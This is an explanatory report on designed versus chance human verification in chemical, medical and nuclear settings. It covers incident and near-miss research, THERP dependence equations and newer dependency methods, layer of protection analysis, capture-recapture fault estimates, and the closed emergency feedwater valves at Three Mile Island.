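# Structural and incidental human verification in automated high-consequence systems

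## What separates a designed check from a chance catch

In safety engineering, verification means confirming that work is correct before a mistake in it can cause harm. Nuclear plants, hospitals, airlines and banks all depend on it, and as machines take over more of the work, people are often left to verify what the machines did. Verification is structural when the process includes a review stage that someone is assigned to carry out, and incidental when someone with no duty to check happens to notice a mistake. The performer is the human or machine that does the work, and the checker is the person who verifies it.

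In a hypothetical case, a technician at a chemical plant services a standby pump in March and leaves its outlet valve shut. An hour later, a colleague on a scheduled check finds that the valve is not in the position listed on the check sheet, opens it and signs. In October the technician makes the same mistake. The plant has since dropped the scheduled check, but an electrician on the way to change a lamp notices the angle of the valve handle and mentions it. Nobody is harmed in either month, and the plant's accident statistics are the same for both. But if the technician forgets again, the March schedule would send someone to check the valve, while the October arrangement relies on someone happening to pass by and notice.

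The shut valve is a latent error, meaning an error with no visible effect until the system needs the faulty part. Here, that would be when the main pump stops. The colleague's visit is a barrier, meaning any equipment, procedure or person placed between an error and harm.

"Near miss" is a vaguer term. In *Patient Safety* (2004), the Institute of Medicine, a US health advisory body, applies it to any act or omission that could have harmed a patient but did not, whether through chance, prevention or mitigation. Under that definition, March and October both count as near misses. In *Defining near misses* (2010), Kessels-Habraken, Van der Schaaf and colleagues argued for a more precise definition after analysing how staff on four units of two Dutch hospitals had handled 143 errors. Staff handled errors that never reached the patient significantly differently from those that did, whether or not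 the patient came to harm.

### How an incident develops, and who stops it

In 1992, Tjerk van der Schaaf, a safety researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, published a model of incidents that separates official barriers from informal ones. As the Institute of Medicine describes it, an incident starts with a human error, a technical fault, an organisational failure, or some combination of these. This creates a dangerous situation, in which the risk has gone up but nothing has happened yet. The system returns to normal if the official barriers hold. These include double-check procedures, standby equipment that cuts in automatically, and teams whose job is to solve problems. If they fail, informal barriers, mostly people, may still detect the trouble, understand it and correct it in time. The event is a near miss if they succeed and an accident if they don't.

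Oddly, under a strict reading of the model, the October valve was a near miss but the March valve was not, because the official barrier worked in March. Comparing near-miss counts from two organisations requires knowing which definition each uses.

Recovery also takes more than noticing a problem. *Recovery uncovered* (2004), an Eindhoven thesis based on five studies in the chemical industry, divides it into detection, explanation and countermeasures. Detection always comes first, but the other two can come in either order, can repeat, and need not both occur. *Importance of indications of deviations for preventing incidents at Seveso sites* (Manuel, Spruijt and colleagues, 2025) describes an incident at a Dutch chemical site in which recovery failed after detection. Before maintenance on a line carrying liquefied natural gas, an operator saw the pressure rising in a section that a closed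 valve should have isolated, and wrote it down in the work permit. The work planner and the person who released the permits both misread the entry. Workers then loosened the bolts of a flange and the gas escaped.

In *If only…* (2010), Habraken and van der Schaaf split recovery into two kinds, following the distinction in the 1992 model. Planned recovery works through organisational and technical defences designed into the system. Unplanned recovery is ad hoc. No procedure requires or supports it, and it depends largely on people's problem-solving abilities.

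These terms closely but imperfectly match structural and incidental verification. Recovery includes both finding and fixing a fault, whereas verification covers only finding it, so an assigned checker may find a fault as intended and then have to improvise the repair. A "chance" catch can also require skill. The electrician had to know how the handle of an open valve sits, but it was by chance that someone who knew this was in the room.

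### What accident and near-miss files can and cannot show

Habraken and van der Schaaf studied 52 medication errors from the database of the Dutch Health Care Inspectorate, all of which had ended in severe harm or death. Using diagrams of causes from an earlier study of the same cases, they looked for every point at which someone or something could have caught the error. They found 127 opportunities, with an average of 2.4 per error and a maximum of 11. Only four errors had none. Each opportunity had failed, been missed by staff, or been absent.

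Of the 127 opportunities, the researchers classed 94 (74%) as planned and 33 (26%) as unplanned, and they found different causes for each kind. The planned opportunities stemmed mostly from organisational failures, above all missing, incomplete or unclear protocols, but also understaffing and a culture in which people skipped required checks. Human lapses also contributed, such as nurses not reading the drug label. The unplanned opportunities stemmed mostly from human factors, with no single cause standing out. People failed to verify a suspicion, did not coordinate with colleagues, or lacked the knowledge to act.

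In most of the unplanned cases, somebody noticed that something was wrong but could not get it corrected. Sometimes a nurse or a patient suspected an overdose and told the physician, but the physician stood by the decision and the patient got the wrong dose.

The authors conclude that failures to catch these errors had more to do with formal barriers than with ad hoc problem solving, which is a fair description of the 52 accidents. But the counts of 94 and 33 can't show which kind of barrier catches more errors, because a file of accidents contains no successful catches. If, for simplicity, all 94 planned opportunities are treated as misses, the planned checks in those hospitals missed one error in a hundred if 9,400 errors reached them over the years, but half if only 188 did. The accident file would be identical in both cases, and the same problem applies to the 33.

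The count probably also overrepresents designed checks, because a protocol leaves paperwork showing that a check should have happened, while no one records that a colleague walked past the bed and might have glanced at the drip. The paper warns of hindsight bias, and the study included no formal test of whether other raters would classify the opportunities the same way.

Manuel and colleagues have a much larger collection with the same limitation, since recovery failed in every incident. It covers 375 incidents from 2004 to 2023 at Dutch sites that handle dangerous quantities of chemicals. For each incident, they identified the first step of recovery that failed. In 52% of the incidents there was no adequate indication that anything was wrong. In 16% there was a sign but nobody detected it, in 12% somebody misdiagnosed it, and in 11% the response failed; the rest were unclear. Missing indications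 probably make up less than 52% of all the failures, because the analysts stopped at the first failure they found in each incident and may have left later ones uncounted. Still, faults that give no sign limit both kinds of verification, because neither an assigned checker nor a passer-by can notice them.

One of the detection failures shows how narrow a designed check can be. A pressure gauge sat between a safety valve and a rupture disc, a thin plate meant to burst before the valve opens. The gauge's reading normally fluctuated, but for nine weeks it stayed at zero because the safety valve was no longer airtight. The operators used the gauge only to see whether the disc had burst, so they did not recognize the constant zero as a sign of a leaking valve. When the disc did burst, vinyl chloride escaped immediately through the valve.

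Near-miss files have the opposite bias, because every case in them ends well. In *Error recovery in a hospital pharmacy*, Kanse, van der Schaaf and colleagues (2006) gathered 31 near misses through confidential reports and follow-up interviews. They concluded that the pharmacy needed to reinforce its habit of following procedures and that extra checks were worth adding. They also considered it essential to support unplanned recovery from problems that no procedure covered.

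Some of the pharmacy's existing checks had begun to lapse because staff thought there were already too many and had lost sight of why they mattered, according to the human-factors specialist Brazier (2007) in *Ergonomics journal April 2006*. Many of the recoveries came from nurses on the wards, not from the pharmacy staff who had made the errors. The nurses were usually carrying out checks that their own procedures required, though in some cases they simply knew enough to see that something was wrong. A designed check can therefore catch an error far from the person who made it.

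Near-miss files also leave out many catches. In *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, van der Schaaf and Kanse studied a Dutch chemical plant with an unusually healthy reporting system, which received about two reports a day and guaranteed freedom from punishment. They asked the operators on one shift to keep a diary for 15 working days of every time they recovered from one of their own mistakes. Twenty-one operators recorded 33 recoveries and said they would normally have reported only three of them.

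None of them mentioned fear or shame. They thought the incident held no lesson, the reporting system was not meant for such things, or the matter was closed because they had fixed it. Yet they rated the potential consequences as serious as those of the incidents usually reported at the plant. The quickest and most complete recoveries are therefore the most likely to go unreported, so a catch rate calculated from incident reports is close to meaningless.

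### Four kinds of check

Much of the vocabulary for designed checks comes from nuclear power. The US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) adopted concepts and practices from the commercial nuclear industry. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018), a review of the human checks used by a British nuclear operator, compares the department's definitions with those used in health care. Four terms matter most.

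| Type of check | Who does it, and when | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Self-checking | The performer alone, thinking through the action and its expected result beforehand and looking at the actual result afterwards | Prevent an error |
| Peer-checking | A colleague beside the performer, before and during the action; the two agree that it is the right action on the right component | Prevent an error |
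| Concurrent verification | Two people at the same time and place, each separately confirming the condition of the component before, during and after the action | Prevent an error that would lead to harm |
| Independent verification | A second person, separated from the action by time and distance, confirming the condition that resulted | Reveal an error already made |

Watson and Sides found that people often confuse checks that prevent an error with checks that reveal one, and the confusion can be damaging. A revealing check is useful only if there is time to correct the error before it takes effect. Checking a standby pump an hour later does no harm, because the pump is idle. But a temporary wire attached to the wrong terminal could shut down critical equipment immediately, so the second person has to be present before it is attached. The check then loses some independence, and the value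 of a second person depends heavily on how far one person's mistake carries over to the other.

Hospitals mostly use the term "double-checking", which has no agreed definition. It can mean rechecking one's own work, checking it together with a colleague, or having a colleague check it independently, so two wards that both report double-checking may be following different procedures.

The same drift happens inside a single procedure. Watson and Sides describe two pairs of operators who must confirm that it is safe to move hazardous material. One pair does the checks in full, separately and at different times, which is more than the procedure asks. In the other pair, one operator checks while the other watches. At the plant they reviewed, two-person checks had become a superficial routine. Staff assumed somebody else would spot any errors, and people checking the work of someone senior might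 not raise a concern. Watson and Sides looked for evidence that the techniques borrowed from nuclear power are as reliable as operators expect, and found none. This doesn't show that the techniques fail, but a safety argument that relies on them rests on an untested assumption.

### A working test for a structural check

This report combines seven conditions into a usable test of whether a check is structural and how far to trust it. Watson and Sides name several of them, in different wording, among the things that help human checking succeed. The condition about authority to stop the work comes chiefly from the overdose cases in the Dutch study. None of these sources puts the seven together as a test.

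1. A particular person or role has the duty to check.
2. A defined event sets the check off, such as the end of a job, a change of shift or a payment above a certain sum.
3. The checker has a criterion, and so knows what would count as wrong.
4. The checker can stop the work or have it corrected, even when someone senior disagrees.
5. The checker examines evidence of their own: the valve itself, and not the performer's tick on the form.
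6. The checker records what they examined and what they found.
7. Somebody measures how often the check finds errors that are really there.

Duty, trigger, criterion and authority determine whether a structural check exists, while separate evidence, a record and measurement affect how useful it is. A check that meets all these conditions can still miss an error, and the miss is then a structural failure. This distinction matters when assigning causes after an accident, because "nobody noticed" can mean that the checker failed or that there was no checker.

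The colleague with the valve sheet in March mostly passes this test, but nobody at the plant knows how often such visits catch a shut valve. The electrician had no duty to check, no trigger and no sheet. The nurse who suspected an overdose had evidence and good judgement but no power to stop the dose, so could not act as a check on the physician. The operators at the vinyl chloride plant had a gauge in front of them, but their criterion covered only a burst disc.

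More generally, that last case suggests that a check is structural only for the errors it is meant to find. If the colleague in March had also spotted a frayed cable beside the pump, that would have been a chance catch, even though an assigned checker made it on an assigned round. Self-checking falls outside the test because it involves no second person, and is better thought of as part of doing the job carefully.

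Measuring whether a check works is the step organisations are most likely to skip, and outsiders cannot easily see that it is missing. A record alone is not a substitute, because an operator who only watched a colleague do the checking could sign the same form as one who repeated every step. Watson and Sides recommend periodically reviewing whether a check works and analysing the errors it finds. Reviewers also need to know about the errors it missed, which leave no entry in the record. To learn about those, somebody has to re-examine the work by other means, or plant known faults and count how many the checker finds.

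### Between assignment and luck

Much of what people notice is neither assigned to them nor pure accident. An employer can make an electrician more likely to recognise a shut valve without making valves part of the electrician's job. Habraken and van der Schaaf recommend training in problem solving as well as the standard checks, with simulation where possible. Brazier's account of the pharmacy study includes the similar idea of having trainers draw practice scenarios from reported near misses.

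The Institute of Medicine argues that where accidents have become rare, people find it hard to stay alert to dangers they never see, and that a weekly or monthly account of a near miss in their own workplace may keep the risk in mind. By the institute's figures, near misses are 7 to 100 times as common as events that cause harm, so there are plenty to report. The institute would also enlist patients, who can ask questions about their treatment or refuse a pill that looks different from yesterday's. But it warns that staff in a hurry may come to rely on the patient, and that many patients are too ill or know too little to help.

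Training and reporting raise the odds of a chance catch, but nobody knows by how much. Woodier, in a University of Nottingham thesis, found limited evidence that learning from near misses has improved safety, even in industries that have done it for longer than health care. Part of the case for reporting also assumes that near misses and accidents have the same causes. When the Institute of Medicine wrote about this, railway research supported the assumption, but nobody had firmly established it for hospitals. Training and reporting are deliberate measures, but they don't make a specific person responsible for checking a specific valve.

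The case for keeping both kinds of verification is that no one can foresee every error. A procedure covers the errors its writers thought of, and Kanse and colleagues found pharmacy problems that no procedure covered. *The Creation and Maintenance of Safety in Nursing Medication Administration Practice* (Kellett, 2025), a nine-month study of two wards in a British hospital, treats nurses' departures from the written procedure as one way they keep drug rounds safe under pressure. The Institute of Medicine goes further, describing health care as a system in which often only the individual professional stands between the patient and harm.

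Simply adding designed checks does not solve the problem either, because the pharmacy's staff let theirs lapse when there seemed to be so many checks. Habraken and van der Schaaf recommend more and better protocols but concede that these will not suit every organisation.

But depending on alert people can leave the underlying fault uncorrected. When the electrician speaks up, the plant gets its valve opened, but the visit is still missing from the schedule. Unless somebody reports the catch, nobody learns that the barrier is gone, and the chemical operators' diaries suggest that people seldom report what they have already put right. A plant can also estimate how often an assigned checker misses a shut valve, test the estimate, and include it in its safety case (the documented argument that the plant is safe enough to run), but it has no such figure for the electrician.

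## How much a second person's check is worth

Safety engineers quantify the value of an assigned checker through human reliability analysis, the part of risk assessment that deals with people's errors. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, divide the work into three phases: identifying the errors people could make, placing them in a model of how an accident would unfold, and estimating a probability for each. The practice began in the 1950s at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, with a study of human error in aircraft weapons systems. By 1967 analysts had a technique that accounted for the effect of one operator's performance on another's.

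The basic measure is the human error probability, which is the number of errors divided by the number of chances to make one. For a checker, only the occasions when an error is present count as chances, so the miss probability is the share of those errors that the checker fails to catch. A colleague who has signed off a thousand correctly set valves hasn't yet shown any ability to find a wrongly set one.

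Suppose a technician makes an error in 3 jobs out of 1,000, and a colleague who checks every job misses 1 error in 10. Multiplying 0.003 by 0.1 gives 0.0003, so 300 errors go undetected in a million jobs instead of 3,000. But this multiplication is valid only if the two people fail independently. Often whatever misled the technician, such as a smudged label or a badly written instruction, is still there to mislead the colleague. Analysts use the term "dependence" when one person's failure makes the next person's failure more likely.

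### Five levels of dependence

The usual allowance for dependence comes from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) set out the method in draft, and the final version followed in 1983. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with an equation for the probability that the second person fails, given that the first has failed. In the equations, k is the probability that the checker would miss the error if independent of the first person. The last two columns apply the equations to the technician and the colleague.

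| Dependence | Chance that the checker misses the error | With k = 0.1 | Undetected errors per million jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.100 | 300 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.145 | 435 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.229 | 686 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.550 | 1,650 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.000 | 3,000 |

The rate of undetected errors is therefore about 0.0007 per job at moderate dependence and 0.00165 at high dependence. Each of the three middle equations is a weighted average of the independent case and certain failure. Certain failure gets a weight of one twentieth at low dependence, one seventh at moderate and one half at high. High dependence is therefore as if the colleague repeated the technician's failure half the time and worked independently the other half.

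At high dependence, a better checker hardly helps. If training cut the colleague's independent miss probability from 0.1 to 0.01, undetected errors would fall only from 1,650 to 1,515 per million. Removing the dependence without the training would reduce them to 300.

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that analysts choose the level of dependence by judging how closely the two tasks are related in function, place and time. For example, one of Kelly and Boring's exercises assigns moderate dependence to a control-room supervisor who reads an emergency procedure aloud and the operator who carries it out.

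Their course materials also include a radiotherapy error from November 1991 that a second person's check could not catch. A patient had come for the last of five treatments for cancer of the nasal septum, and the physicist who had run the first four was unavailable. A substitute physicist picked up another patient's chart, which was lying to the left of the console, and programmed the machine from the treatment card inside it. The substitute and a resident physician then checked the machine's printout of its settings against that same chart, so the two agreed despite the error.

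As the treatment began, one of three observers asked how long it would take. The resident said about a minute and a half, while the physicist said more than 400 seconds. The resident went back to the chart and found the mistake. By then the patient's lips had received an unintended dose of 76 centigray. The patient had shown no ill effects by the time investigators visited.

If the physicist had mistyped a number, comparing the printout with the chart could well have exposed it. But when the chart itself was wrong, there was complete dependence between the two people's checks, even though they made the same comparison. The level of dependence therefore has to be judged separately for each kind of error, and a single figure for "the second check" can hide a kind that the check cannot catch.

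Watson and Sides describe a related weakness in the design of checks. If the first person shares their findings before the second person looks, the second person forms an expectation and may miss the error because of it. They add that in some cases two people do worse than one. THERP's equations alone can't produce that result, because even complete dependence leaves no more errors than having no checker. But the equations hold the technician's error rate fixed. If the technician takes less care because a colleague will check the work, and errs 6 times in 1,000 instead of 3, then high dependence gives 3,300 undetected errors per million jobs, 300 more than the careful technician would leave with no checker.

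### THERP's estimates for checkers

The 1983 handbook also has a table estimating the probability that someone checking another person's work will miss an error. For a routine check, the estimate is 0.1 with written materials, such as a list of valve positions, and 0.2 without them. It is 0.05 for a one-off check where something has alerted the checker, and 0.01 for a check that requires active participation, such as taking a measurement. The estimate is 0.5 for a second checker on a routine task, or for the reader in a two-person team who also checks the person doing the work. The handbook allows no credit for more than two checkers.

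Each figure has an error factor of 5, so the 0.1 for a routine check means a range of 0.02 to 0.5. An analyst also has to decide whether a figure in the table already accounts for a checker who expects to find nothing wrong. If it does, applying a dependence equation as well would count that expectation twice. Swain and Guttmann say in the draft that their probabilities should be adequate for comparing different arrangements within a plant and for gross comparisons among plants. The table's ranking is therefore probably more useful than any one number. Having the checker measure something is likely to catch more errors than adding another signature.

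### Testing the dependence values

The weights of one twentieth, one seventh and one half have no documented technical basis, according to Yang and Park. The handbook recommended revising them as data came in, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park try to replace them with measurements. They first rewrite the equations as one, in which a is the degree of dependence in per cent:

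chance of a second failure after a first = [a + (100 − a)k] / 100

Setting a to 5, 14.3 or 50 gives back the low, moderate and high equations. In an experiment, the chance on the left can be counted. If w is the number of trials in which people failed the first action, and m the number in which they failed both, the chance is m/w. Solving for a gives:

a = 100(m − wk) / [w(1 − k)]

Suppose four people fail the first action, two of them also fail the second, and k is 0.001. Then a is just under 50%, the value THERP uses for high dependence. If the formula gives a negative value for a, Yang and Park set it to zero.

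Yang and Park's data came from student operators raising a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. Professional operators also took part in the wider programme but rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. The estimated dependence ranged from about 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. Yang and Park conclude that no single level of dependence can represent this range.

The experiment is too small to show whether THERP's values are right. Each pair of actions had 12 to 16 trials, and a student failed both actions in only one or two of them. No more than about five students failed the first action of any pair, so the lowest result above zero that the formula could give was about 20%. It could not have produced THERP's 5% or 14.3% even if those values were correct.

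The choice of k matters too. Yang and Park had no error rate free of dependence, so they borrowed 0.001 from SPAR-H, another US method. In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) trace that figure to simple acts such as pressing a button or turning a dial, and warn analysts not to leave out the thinking that most tasks involve. Several of the students' steps involved gathering information or planning a response. The students failed one step in a third of all trials. If that were the step's error rate without dependence, its estimated dependence on an earlier step would drop from 53% to 30%. The true figure is probably in between, because some of those failures may have carried over from earlier steps.

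In a regression, six possible influences together explained a little over a third of the variation in dependence. Dependence was lower when the two actions took place in different areas of the display or were different types of task. It was higher when the actions called for different kinds of thinking, perhaps because a diagnosis and the action that follows it form one continuous piece of work.

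All of this concerns one student performing two successive steps. Analysts also apply THERP's equations to two people, but an experiment on how one slip affects a person's chance of making another provides little evidence of how often a colleague would catch a slip.

### Looking for the shared cause

Another criticism is that THERP treats the first error as if it caused the second. Boring argues that the dependence comes from conditions both people share. On this view, the trouble was that the physicist and the resident relied on the same chart, not that the physicist's mistake made the resident careless. Two newer methods from the US nuclear industry and its regulator put more weight on finding shared causes.

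*Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System Human Reliability Analysis* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2022) describes the regulator's method, IDHEAS-DEP. The analyst first asks whether two human failures involve the same function or system, occur close together in time, and involve the same people, location or procedure. If every answer is no, the analyst treats the failures as independent. Dependence is complete if a faulty shared procedure is likely to cause the first failure and nobody has a chance to recover from the fault before the second action.

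In intermediate cases, the analyst asks how the first failure affects the conditions for the second. The first failure may have used up time or staff, or left people misunderstanding the situation. The analyst can then recalculate the second error probability in detail or add a preset screening value. For failures linked by a common system and line of thought, the screening values are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. The analyst can also ignore an influence if, for example, a separate crew or a different kind of signal would correct the misunderstanding.

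When only one influence applies, the screening arithmetic has the same form as THERP's, with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 in place of one twentieth, one seventh and one half. A checker with an independent miss probability of 0.1 would then have a miss probability of 0.145, 0.19 or 0.37. The result equals THERP's at the lowest level and is noticeably lower at the highest. The main difference is that the analyst has to name what links the two failures, which also identifies something the plant can change.

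Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued the guidance as a research letter in 2021. The commission invited public comment on it in *Research Information Letter Report* (2025), with a deadline of 26 January 2026. Letters in this series are not regulatory guidance, though the commission's offices may take them into account. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra have gathered supporting data from simulators, operating records and experiments, including a table on dependence. They say that many older methods lacked a strong base of data, and that the resulting uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions.

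The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) published the final version of the industry's alternative in 2025. Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, say that traditional analysis assumes full dependence between all the human failures in an accident sequence unless the analyst can justify something less, which can leave thousands or tens of thousands of combinations to review. Their method starts from the cause instead. The analyst groups actions that serve the same safety function or support system, and must plausibly explain how one misunderstanding would defeat all of them.

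Each group becomes a separate event in the risk model, much as engineers treat a common fault that could disable several pumps together. If the individual failure probabilities are within a factor of ten of each other, the analyst can use the lowest as a rough ceiling, since a cause that defeats every action can't occur more often than the rarest individual failure. Otherwise, the analyst estimates the shared failure directly. The model also includes a minimum probability for combinations that nobody has analysed, so that multiplying many small numbers doesn't make a disaster look impossible.

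Reviewers who examined the method in April 2026 found no fundamental flaws. But they asked for better documentation of its central step, in which analysts identify the groups, and suggested more testing for hazards such as earthquakes. Neither method was designed mainly for one person checking another's work, so a plant that used either one for that would still need to measure how often its checkers miss errors.

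### When a human action earns credit

Chemical plants and refineries often use a simpler calculation called layer of protection analysis. The analyst estimates how often something starts to go wrong, such as a cooling failure, and multiplies that frequency by the failure probability of each safeguard that qualifies as an independent protection layer. If cooling fails once in ten years, an operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and a relief valve fails one time in a hundred, the accident should happen about once in 10,000 years.

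A safeguard earns credit only if it passes four tests. The table applies them to the colleague on the scheduled check and the passing electrician, who both found the standby pump's valve shut.

| Test | What it requires | The scheduled check in March | The electrician in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The safeguard works regardless of what caused the trouble or whether other safeguards have failed | Passes if the colleague took no part in the servicing and looks at the valve itself | Passes: the electrician knew nothing of the technician's work |
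| Specific | It is meant to detect and stop this particular event | Passes: the sheet lists this valve and its correct position | Fails: the errand was to change a lamp |
| Dependable | It works often enough, and soon enough, to justify the credit | Passes only with evidence of the miss probability and enough time to act | Fails: the visit depended on a broken lamp |
| Auditable | Somebody can inspect and test it | Passes if the plant keeps the sheets and tests the check | Fails: there is nothing to inspect |

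The human action that analysts most often credit is an operator's response to an alarm. To credit it, they require that the alarm not rely on the instrument whose failure caused the trouble, that the operator have clear instructions, and that there be time to notice, decide and act. They do not normally credit a person with catching their own error when that error started the event.

The usual limit on the credit is a factor of ten, so the analyst assumes the person fails at least one time in ten. A safeguard normally also has to achieve a factor of ten to count as a layer. A checker with an independent miss probability of 0.1 therefore only just qualifies, and on THERP's figures even low dependence would raise that probability to 0.145 and disqualify the check. Layer of protection analysis gives no partial credit in such cases. That makes it cruder than THERP in this respect, but it also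 prevents an analyst from making a weak check look adequate by choosing a favourable level of dependence.

### What a chance catch is worth

The electrician is independent, and independence is often the weakest part of designed checks. The observer in the radiotherapy room was also independent, and the observer's question was useful partly because it did not start from the chart. An independent bystander can catch by chance exactly the kind of error that a performer and an assigned checker both miss, but independence does not make such a catch likely.

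If a passer-by has a 1 in 20 chance of seeing a shut valve before the pump is needed, and recognises the problem half the time, the chance of a catch is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 1 in 40. Of the technician's 3,000 errors in a million jobs, 2,925 would remain, compared with 300 after an independent designed check. Matching that check would take 91 passers-by for every fault, each noticing independently. In practice they would not be independent, because a valve hidden behind a pipe is hidden from everyone who walks past.

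One catch in 40 is also only an average. There is about a 36% chance that nobody would catch any of the 40, and about a 26% chance of two or more catches. Managers at two plants with the same habits could therefore reach quite different conclusions about how alert their staff are.

If somebody reports the one catch, the plant's file will contain a single fault, which an observant electrician noticed in time. The other 39 are latent errors that go unreported because nobody noticed the valves. Anyone judging by the file would conclude that people at this plant catch the faults that matter, when they actually catch 2.5% of them.

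An analyst gives no credit for a chance catch in the risk model, because the 0.975 miss probability rests on an invented 1 in 20. The real figure would change without warning if the lamp lasted longer or the electrician took another route. If a chance catch does happen, it is a benefit not counted in the safety case, and also evidence that a fault got past every check the plant was relying on.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

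Planting known faults is one way to learn how many errors a check misses. Another is to have two people review the same work separately and compare the errors they find.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults in a document and a second finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 20. If the second reviewer also found half of all the faults, the document has about 30. The estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, 20 × 15 / 10. Together the reviewers found 25 different faults, so about 5 remain.

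Biologists developed this method, known as capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals caught on a first visit and count how many they catch again on a second. Software engineers have applied it to inspections of documents and code, and *Right or Wrong?* (2016), a statistics article, applies it to checking the numbers in a report.

The weak point is again dependence, because some faults are easy for almost everyone to find and others are hard for anybody. Suppose the document contains 50 faults, 8 of them so obvious that both reviewers find them. Of the 42 hard ones, the first reviewer finds 12 and the second finds 7. If they find these independently, about 2 will be on both lists. The totals are again 20 and 15, with 10 in common, so the formula still gives 30. That implies 5 faults remain unfound, when the actual number is 25.

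The obvious faults inflate the overlap, which overstates how good the second reviewer is at finding faults in general. Anything else that leads both reviewers to the same faults has this effect, such as shared training, the same checklist or a conversation before the review. Two reviewers who work side by side and hand in identical lists of 20 faults would produce an estimate of 20 in all, with none left to find. The estimate will be too high if the reviewers divide the document between them, because they will find few of the same faults.

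More reviewers allow better estimates, because statisticians can use models in which some faults are harder to find than others. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* recommends such a model for software inspections. It also reports that with fewer than four inspectors no model was accurate enough, and that the estimates could be substantially too low. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001), which used data from real inspections, also found that accuracy depended strongly on the number of inspectors. When only two reviewers have each read the whole document, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

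## Nuclear power: the closed valves at Three Mile Island and the rule that followed

US regulators began to require second-person checks of valve positions at nuclear plants after the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Early in the accident, operators found two safety system valves shut that should have been open. The shut valves did not cause the reactor damage, but regulators later cited them as perhaps the most notorious case of a staff error making an event worse.

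### Eight minutes without emergency feedwater

In a reactor like Three Mile Island's Unit 2, hot water from the core passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water. The steam drives the turbine, and making it removes heat from the reactor. Feedwater pumps keep the steam generators full. If those pumps stop, emergency feedwater pumps start automatically and send water down two lines. (Many plants call this system auxiliary feedwater.) At Unit 2, each line had a valve that was supposed to be open except during a particular test of the pumps.

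Staff closed both valves for that test on 26 March. Two days later, shortly after 4 a.m., the main feedwater pumps stopped while the reactor was at 97% power. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, but radioactive decay in the fuel kept producing heat. Three emergency pumps started as designed, and within 14 seconds an operator saw that they were running. The shut valves blocked all their water, and the steam generators boiled dry in less than two minutes.

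Two lights in the control room showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. About eight minutes into the accident, someone realised that no emergency feedwater was reaching the steam generators, though witnesses disagreed about who. Craig Faust, a control-room operator, looked at the lights for another pair of valves on the system, which were open, and then at the lights for the two closed valves. Faust opened the closed valves, and the water began to flow.

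Investigators never established why the valves were shut. The most likely explanations were that staff had not reopened them after the test, that someone had closed them later from a control point elsewhere in the plant, or that the operators had closed them by mistake in the first moments of the accident. A second person's check at the end of the test would have caught only the first error. The closed valves are therefore a plausible but unconfirmed example of failed verification, though they are famous as one.

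If the valves did stay shut for two days, several crews missed it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that crews did not systematically check the plant's status and valve positions when shifts changed. Anyone in the control room could look at the lights, but nobody was assigned to check them at a set time, and a shift supervisor testified that the room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Faust had the duty and the authority to restore the water supply, but he began looking for a shut valve only after the steam generators had run dry. No designed check led to this emergency recovery.

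The official finding was that the eight minutes without emergency feedwater had no significant effect on the outcome, although they added to the operators' confusion about their main problem. That problem was a relief valve that had opened to release pressure from the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. Its light in the control room showed only that a signal had been sent to close it. The operators believed the valve had closed and worried about overfilling the system, so they cut the emergency injection of cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission concluded that if the operators had not cut the injection, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

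The plant also had a designed check for an open relief valve. Staff were required to close a backup valve if the pipe leading from the relief valve rose above 130°F. But the pipe had been well above that temperature before the accident, and staff had left the backup valve open. Operators were used to high readings, which they put down to a slight leak, so these readings no longer alerted them to an open relief valve.

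Someone closed the backup valve after 2 hours and 22 minutes. On one account, a representative of the reactor's manufacturer had asked by telephone whether it was shut. An operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, but also that the crew could think of nothing else to try. It is therefore unclear whether the leak ended because of the representative's question, the supervisor's suggestion or a guess.

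### Item I.C.6 of the action plan

In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a bulletin telling plants to verify that their emergency feedwater valves were open and to review the positions of all safety-related valves. In November 1980 the NRC set a broader requirement in its post-accident plan, NUREG-0737. Under Item I.C.6, plants had to review their procedures and revise them where necessary to ensure an effective system for verifying that staff had carried out operating activities correctly.

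The NRC's *Information Notice No. 84-51* (1984) reproduces the details of the rule. The NRC based it on a draft industry standard and extended part of that standard from maintenance to surveillance testing, the routine testing of safety equipment. The Three Mile Island valves had been shut for a test, so a rule limited to maintenance would not have covered them. Plants also had to make sure that control-room operators knew about changes in equipment status.

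A second qualified person was to verify measures such as tagging, except if this would mean significant radiation exposure. When equipment important to safety went back into service, a second qualified operator was to verify that its valves and switches were correctly set. A plant could skip this check only if it could safely run a functional test that proved they were all in the right position.

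The NRC does not seem to have quantified the expected benefit of the second check. *Task I.C*, the agency's record of how it dealt with this group of post-accident measures, states only that the NRC clarified the item, I.C.6, and issued requirements. Analysts did estimate a benefit for a neighbouring item, a long-term programme to improve plant procedures. They assumed that better procedures would cut operating staff's errors by 30%, which lowered the calculated frequency of a core melt in one common reactor type from 7.8 to 5.6 per 100,000 years of operation.

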